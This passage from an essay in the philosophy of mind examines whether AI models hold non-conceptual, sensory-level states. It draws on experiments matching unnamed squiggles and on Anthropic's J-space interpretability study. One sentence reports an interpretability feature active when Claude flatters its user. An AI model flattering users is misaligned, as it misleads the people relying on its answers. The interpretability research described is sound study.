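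Lovering and Pavlick treat a concept and the meaning of a word as interchangeable, but concede that people have concepts they cannot express precisely. Their comparison with people shows that someone can have separate names for two classes without reliably telling the classes apart. They asked 150 people to sort new pictures into the 18 classes, and the most common answer was right 63 per cent of the time. People regularly confused two classes that differed only in the edge, although they had been given a different name for each.

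### Matching things with and without names

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues tested whether vision-language models depend on names when they compare images. The models had to pick which of four candidates matched an item marked "Ref". This requires a model to identify the same thing again, but not to name it, since "the one marked Ref" works like McDowell's "that shade".

For photographs, the researchers sorted the marked points on objects such as bicycles and aeroplanes by hand into those with familiar names, such as a pedal, and those without, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. This gave 11,362 questions about named points and 11,792 about unnamed ones. For drawings, they compared ten familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, with squiggles that a program drew as smooth curves through random points. For faces, they compared celebrities whom the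 model could name with people who do not exist. An image generator produced four pictures of every face, real or invented, so that its artefacts would not reveal the answer. All the faces belonged to one demographic group so that the models could not rely on coarse differences.

The table shows how much higher the privileged readout, which compares visual tokens at the marked places, scored than the model's own answers. The model answered both immediately and after written reasoning, and the comparison uses the better of those two scores.

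| Material | Model | Gap with names (points) | Gap without names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of objects | Qwen3-VL-2B | 11.3 | 18.0 |
| Parts of objects | Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.3 | 13.7 |
| Parts of objects | InternVL3.5-2B | 22.8 | 17.4 |
| Shapes | Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.7 | 45.2 |
| Shapes | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1 | 29.0 |
| Faces | Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 29.7 |
| Faces | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.6 | 8.4 |

In most cases the gap is wider without names. The clearest example is Qwen3-VL-2B on squiggles, where the model scored 29.0 per cent, close to guessing, and the readout scored 74.2. The smallest InternVL model is an exception, with a wider gap for named parts. It got only 28.1 per cent of those questions right when it answered at once, so it may have been too weak at the task for names to help. For the larger Qwen model, the difference between known and unknown faces is less than a point.

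Written reasoning helped when the model could put the shapes into words. It raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on familiar shapes from 54.1 to 97.3 per cent. On squiggles, it lowered the larger model's accuracy from 57.1 to 37.7 per cent. In one example, the smaller model described the marked squiggle as a tangle with a "roof-like" top, found the same roof in one of the candidates, and chose wrongly. But a lack of names cannot fully explain the harm, because reasoning also lowered the smaller model's accuracy on known celebrities, from 77.1 to 59.2 per cent. The researchers counted a face as known if the model named it in at least one of four pictures, so the model may often have reasoned from the wrong name.

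When the logit lens was applied to a visual token for a star in Gemma-3-12B, the most probable words were unrelated to the shape for about 30 layers, then included "triangle" and "pointed", and became "star" at around layer 34. A token for a squiggle gave "legs". These words show that the token's internal state moved towards the model's vocabulary, but they don't show that the model used the words to answer.

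### Teaching names and teaching comparison

Shahgir and colleagues then taught two models arbitrary names for ten squiggles. They trained the models on single images, with questions such as what the shape was called, and never on comparing two images. The names were ordinary nouns such as "anchor", human names such as "John", or random strings such as "5F1FT3".

| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B (%) | Gemma-3-4B (%) |
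|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| Matching squiggles | 98.7 | 98.7 |

All three sets of names helped, and the Qwen model now matched one brick with another in its written reasoning. The learned names also have some of the generality that Evans required, because the models could use them in a task they had not been trained on. However, learning to name ten shapes also requires learning to tell them apart. The readout of the internal states also improved after this training, so better visual discrimination could explain part of the gain. A control group that learned to distinguish the shapes without naming them would help separate the two effects.

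The last row shows models that trained on 1,000 examples of the matching task itself and then matched new squiggles of the same complexity. As expected after this practice, they did better than any model that had learned names. More importantly, their ability transferred to shapes they had never seen. Qwen3-VL-2B matched mazes on a five-by-five grid with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 28.6 per cent before training, though this fell to 62.8 per cent for the largest mazes. It had no names for the mazes, so Shahgir and colleagues conclude that it had learned to compare shapes directly. Learning names is therefore not the only way to improve the answers.

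### Whether missing names explain the gap

Zhang made the same comparison of squiggles and familiar shapes with input-matched probes. Both the probe and the model were more accurate on familiar shapes, and the gap between their accuracies was only 1.8 points larger for squiggles in Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.8 points larger in the 2B model.

With calibrated output, the 8B model still has a gap of 19.0 points for familiar shapes, close to its 21.3 for squiggles. The 2B model still has a gap of 6.0 points for squiggles but none for familiar shapes. The squiggles' lack of names might therefore explain some of the 2B model's difficulty, although the intervals around its two estimates overlap.

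Another of Zhang's results counts against the idea that models simply turn familiar shapes into words. The 8B model could name the marked shape, and when given a shape's name, it always found the right letter. If it had answered by naming the shape and then using the name to find the letter, it should have been right about 82 per cent of the time, but it was right 63 per cent of the time. It therefore did not reliably combine two steps it could do separately.

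The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shahgir and colleagues used a different answer format, in which the same 8B model matched familiar shapes 99.7 per cent of the time. A readout could therefore outperform the model's answers on these shapes by at most 0.3 points. In Zhang's format, the model made many more mistakes with familiar shapes, so a larger gap was possible. How much names help a model seems to depend on how the question is put. A fair test would use one format, familiar and unfamiliar shapes that the model matches equally accurately, and a probe at the answer position.

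Names are also hard to separate from familiarity. Celebrities and stars appear many times in training data, which may have improved models' visual states as well as their vocabulary. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the readout, which uses no words, matched known faces 97.2 per cent of the time and unknown faces 70.8 per cent. Training a model to match squiggles, which have no names, later improved its accuracy by 15.7 points on named parts but only 5.7 points on unnamed parts. We would not expect this difference if the two groups differed only in whether they had names, so the named parts may simply be easier to recognise.

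### What the experiments show about the two claims

Both studies support a modest version of the state claim, that a model with no name for a squiggle can still be in a state that distinguishes it from others. The privileged readout is weak evidence for this, since it may only detect identical pixels. Zhang's probe is better evidence because, in the 8B model, it often recovered the right match from the answer position, where no squiggle appears. The model must therefore have compared the shapes to some extent.

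Whether the model lacks a concept of the squiggle depends on what counts as having a concept. The model has no word for the squiggle. By Kelly's condition, the 2B model also lacks a demonstrative concept of it, because it can hardly pick out the marked squiggle a second time. The 8B model is a harder case because some of its attention heads match the squiggle with its copy, though the match does not reliably affect the answer. Kelly requires an ability that the subject can use in thought, and a match confined to a few heads does not seem to be enough. Neither study tested whether the models could freely combine their states for unnamed squiggles with other representations.

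The content claim gets much less support. Even if names had made all the difference, the visual states for stars and squiggles could have had the same kind of content, with only the star's state connected to a word. A defender of non-conceptual content should expect names to make no difference, as Zhang's result suggests for the larger model, because on Peacocke's account someone who knows the word "star" sees a star's outline in the same non-conceptual way as someone who does not. But a critic can also explain the equal gaps by saying that both contents are conceptual. Evidence for the content claim would have to concern the structure of the states, for example whether a squiggle's state specifies its outline point by point, as scenario content would, or as a combination of reusable parts such as "loop" and "corner".

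Philosophers disagree about whether a visual state is conceptual if words can influence it. Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller hold that a state has non-conceptual content only if a subject's other knowledge cannot affect how it arises. By that standard, the visual tokens that change when a question precedes the picture would be conceptual. Tye disagrees, arguing that knowing about vases may help someone see an ambiguous figure as a vase instead of two faces, but that she could have had the same experience without the concept of a vase. The relevant experiment is to test whether a network can reach the same visual state without the word that normally produces it.

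### Features without labels

Much of the evidence about what networks represent internally comes from methods that begin or end with words. To train a probe, a researcher must decide in advance what to look for and know the right answer for each example. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that probes therefore cannot discover contents that nobody anticipated. A researcher with labels for "star" and "circle" can find states that distinguish stars from circles, but those labels won't reveal what else the network represents.

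Sparse autoencoders avoid the first problem because they produce a list of features without labels, but somebody still has to interpret the list. In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Chalmers discusses, just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude did the interpreting. Chalmers allows that some of the others may carry information that is useful to the network but hard for people to interpret. If sensory-level states are more specific than any vocabulary, they are likely to be among these other features, along with noise. A survey of labelled features would then make a network look more conceptual than it is.

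Verbal labels can also mislead by suggesting a concept that the model may lack. Researchers gave the label "sycophancy" to a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user. As Chalmers observes, someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The label describes when the feature is active, which does not show that the model has the concept. Similarly, a feature that researchers have no word for may still be conceptual, since that depends on whether the network has the concept.

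Random squiggles avoid the problem because a researcher can specify them with numbers. She could move one of the points that define a squiggle in small steps and record which features respond, as vision researchers do with curves. She could then remove the features nobody had managed to label and measure how much worse the model became at matching squiggles and at matching stars. If it lost much more accuracy on squiggles, the model would be using the unlabelled features for visual processing that researchers had missed by searching for nameable concepts.

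## Which internal states a language model can put into words

Whether a model can put an internal state into words is a separate question from whether researchers can label it, which depends partly on their own vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to answer the first question for Anthropic's Claude models by looking for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to produce a given word, immediately or later. These directions account for a small part of the activations but strongly influence what the model reports and how it reasons silently. The rest of the activations might seem the obvious place to look for sensory-level representations, because a model can have those without putting them into words.

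### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats directions as if they meant the same thing in every layer. The Jacobian lens instead takes into account what the later layers would do. Suppose someone slightly changes the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. For small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

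$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the usual output step, or unembedding,

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where the rows of $W$ are the vocabulary vectors and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model say.

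Averaging matters because a state's effect depends on how the model uses it in each passage. The table uses invented numbers to show how much a state that represents a spider might raise the scores of three words in different contexts.

| Context | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the animal's legs | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A question about what its web is made of | 1 | 0 | 4 |
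| A request to name the animal | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A lens based only on the question about legs would label the state "eight". Averaging over contexts gives "spider", the only word that the state makes more likely in all of them.

### A small part of the activations

At each layer, the lens gives one vector $v_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so combinations of all these vectors could typically reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few at a time, with no negative weights:

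$$h = \sum_{w\in S} a_w v_w + r, \qquad a_w \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k.$$

Here $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens, usually no more than 25, chosen to bring the sum as close to $h$ as possible. The J-space is the set of all possible sums of this form. The sum is the activation's J-space component, and $r$ is the remainder. In the layers where the lens works best, the J-space explains at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explain.

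To test whether this small part matters, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model gave that answer. They then exchanged the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby":

$$h' = h + V(c' - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h.$$

The columns of $V$ are the two vectors, its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ extracts the coordinates $c$, and $c'$ is $c$ with its two entries swapped. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model answered "Rugby".

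Next, they built a vector for each concept from the model's activations when it was asked about that concept, and split the vector into its J-space component and the remainder. They then swapped each part between pairs of concepts, scaling both edits to the same size. Swapping the J-space components brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainders, which carried about 93 per cent of the variation. The effect of swapping the remainders disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

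Similar swaps changed reasoning the model never wrote down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in its middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6".

### What fails without the J-space

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the words the model was most likely to say next, to avoid simply blocking the answer. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical and finding answers in a passage. Its scores for summarisation, translation, analogies and decoding a simple cipher fell well below those of the intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On questions that required an unspoken intermediate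 step, its accuracy fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. Its accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

The results only partly fit the distinction that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues draw between automatic abilities, which survive suppression of the J-space, and flexible ones, which fail. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, but suppression badly damaged performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Choosing an answer from a list may depend less on the J-space than producing one does. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will depend on it.

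When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state as it processed a Spanish passage, its answers identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. The word was therefore active while the model wrote Spanish, but the model did not depend on it to choose the language, so other states must have guided the writing.

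### Layers, faces and proteins

If the model's layers are numbered from 0 (first) to 100 (last), the J-space contains almost nothing meaningful before about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, it contains words for what the model is working on, many of which appear in neither the input nor the output. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token. The researchers call these three ranges "sensory", "workspace" and "motor".

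The label "sensory" is an analogy based on position, and an early state need not be perceptual, as the frog's "bug detectors" show. The lack of words in the early layers might also be a fault of the lens, since the averaged Jacobian has to bridge more layers there. To check the boundary without the lens, the researchers replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two,

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

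in sentences such as one about a country that someone's sister wanted to visit. In early layers, the activations moved smoothly from one country to the other as $\alpha$ increased. From about layer 38, they stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. This is good evidence that processing changes at that depth. It is weak evidence that the early layers have a sensory format, because a layer that merely passed on the mixed input would also change smoothly.

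Two of the examples sound more perceptual, although both inputs were text. When the model was given a face drawn in keyboard characters, the lens showed that the model recognised it as a face. When the model had seen only the letters of a fluorescent protein's amino-acid sequence, the lens gave words for the protein's function. In both cases, the lens picked up what the model recognised, not the arrangement of characters that made recognition possible. A sensory-level state would be more likely to represent the position or width of the eyes in the drawing, and these examples provide no evidence about such states.

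### Line length

The most relevant experiment concerns the length of a line of text. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with line breaks at a regular width and asked it to do three tasks. During each task, they replaced any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

| Task | Positions with numbers in the lens | Response | Response after the swap |
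|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Line break in about the right place | No change |
| Give the line length | 20 | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the line length | More than 20 | "F" | "S" |

Across 11 passages, the model generally used the line length to place a break without any number appearing in the lens, but numbers appeared when it needed the length to answer a question. They appeared most often in the first-letter task, even though that task didn't require the model to write a number.

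The unchanged line break is limited evidence, because if no number was active while the model continued the passage, there was almost nothing to swap. Adding a strong "sixty" to the J-space during that task would be a better test. The experiment also does not identify the internal state that determines where the break goes. That state probably resembles the curved representation of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Sonnet 4.5 is a different network.

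When the researchers told the model to count silently, the lens at the end of a 40-character line showed "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The words may come from a graded count in which nearby lengths have similar states, which would explain this spread. But the conversion from count to word is unreliable. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true length ranged from 14 to 56 per cent, depending on how the researchers phrased the instruction.

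### Why the remainder is not a sensory category

Line length can stay outside the J-space, but this does not show that it is sensory, because grammatical tense can too. When the model predicted the next word of a story, it chose one in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. Parts of speech gave similar results.

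The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for features with little connection to the J-space. They found features for such things as the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. These features track something in the text, but they are better described as bookkeeping than as perception. The first digit of a page range, for example, looks like any other digit, and its role depends on a convention of scholarly writing.

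Another experiment shows that part of the remainder depends closely on the stimulus. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "Python" became much more active in the J-space. A probe for Python with the J-space component removed hardly responded to the instruction, though it responded strongly to real Python code. The researchers found the same pattern for capital letters, verb tense and parts of speech. By Beck's standard of stimulus dependence, all of these states look perceptual. Parts of speech meet this standard as easily as capital letters do, so stimulus dependence does not isolate the sensory states either.

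The remainder also contains things the model can say, because the lens has vectors only for single tokens. It shows "prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, as two separate words, and shows "photosynthesis" only as "phot". The researchers built a second lens for about 12,700 common words, including words made of several tokens, and it recovered "photosynthesis" in full. A third lens, which works with whole phrases, accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in Haiku 4.5's activations, though this figure uses a rescaled measure and is not directly comparable with the 10 per cent for the J-space. Still, what counts as sayable depends partly on the lens, and how a tokeniser splits a word cannot determine whether a state is sensory.

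### Commentary and replication

Anthropic developed both the method and the models. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights, but Anthropic has published code for using the lens on open models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of several experts Anthropic invited to comment, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). This makes it less likely that those findings are peculiar to Claude.

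The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the global neuronal workspace theory, which inspired the study. According to the theory, specialised processes in the brain work without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the discovery of the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research". They treat line length as routine information that stays outside the workspace until a task requires it. Their commentary is not wholly independent, because they discussed the study with one of its authors while it was in progress, and the researchers ran some of the analyses in response to their questions.

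Dehaene and Naccache also point out several differences from the brain. Human working memory usually holds three or four items, whereas about 25 J-lens vectors can be active at once. But many of these are near-synonyms, and later tests suggested that each layer holds only one or two separate ideas. Loops between brain areas sustain the human workspace, while information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing change called ignition. They thought that the study had not fully demonstrated ignition in the model, though they acknowledge that the later experiment with mixed country names suggests it.

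One proposed experiment would show a model an image at increasing contrast, to see whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. This would also be a better way to look for sensory-level states than the experiments with text. If a state grew stronger with the contrast before any word for the object appeared, it would depend on the image in a graded way without yet being verbal. Researchers would still have to show that the model could use that state.

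According to workspace theory, being conscious of something means having it in the workspace, so Claude would not be conscious of a line length that only guides a line break. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare this case with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual system can guess where an object is but report no awareness of seeing it. They take no position on whether Claude has any experiences.

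### Poised without being a word

Tye's account requires content that is poised to affect beliefs and desires and is non-conceptual. States in the J-space meet a version of the first requirement, since they affect the model's reasoning and reports. They are poor candidates for the second because each one corresponds to a word, and some also combine freely with other abilities, as Evans thought concepts must. Replacing the state for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. Such swaps were less reliable for other subjects, and simple swaps between number words never worked.

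States outside the J-space influence reasoning mainly by changing the J-space. In 90 questions that required an unspoken step, swapping the part of that step's representation that lies outside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 28 per cent of cases, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed.

A network's state can be poised without belonging to the J-space if it can change what the J-space contains when a task requires it. Similarly, perception can affect beliefs by causing thoughts. Someone who sees wet pavement may think that it has rained, and her visual state is still poised even though it affects her beliefs through that thought.

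Line length is the study's best candidate for a sensory state. It guides the line break without a number word, and the model can use it in an answer or a further inference as soon as it needs to. Capital letters are a weaker candidate because, although a state outside the J-space tracks them, the experiment did not test whether the model could reason from that state. Tense also seems to work without words and to be available for answers and inference, but it is a grammatical category rather than something people see, so these two properties are not enough to make a state sensory. The case for line length also depends on its map-like structure, and the evidence for that structure comes from an older model.

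The study could easily have missed other candidates, because its method looks for states linked to words. The researchers acknowledge that the workspace may include more than the J-space. They also suggest that models able to generate images might develop a visual component in their workspace, since their output would not be limited to words.

Even for line length, the study shows only that the same information is available in both kinds of task. The model might use one state to place a line break and compute the length separately when asked for it. Researchers could test this by locating the count that controls line breaks in Sonnet 4.5, shifting it by ten characters, and asking the model how long the line is. If the number in the J-space and the model's answer also shifted by ten, the state that places the break would be poised in Tye's sense. If only the line break moved, that state would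 be closer to a reflex.
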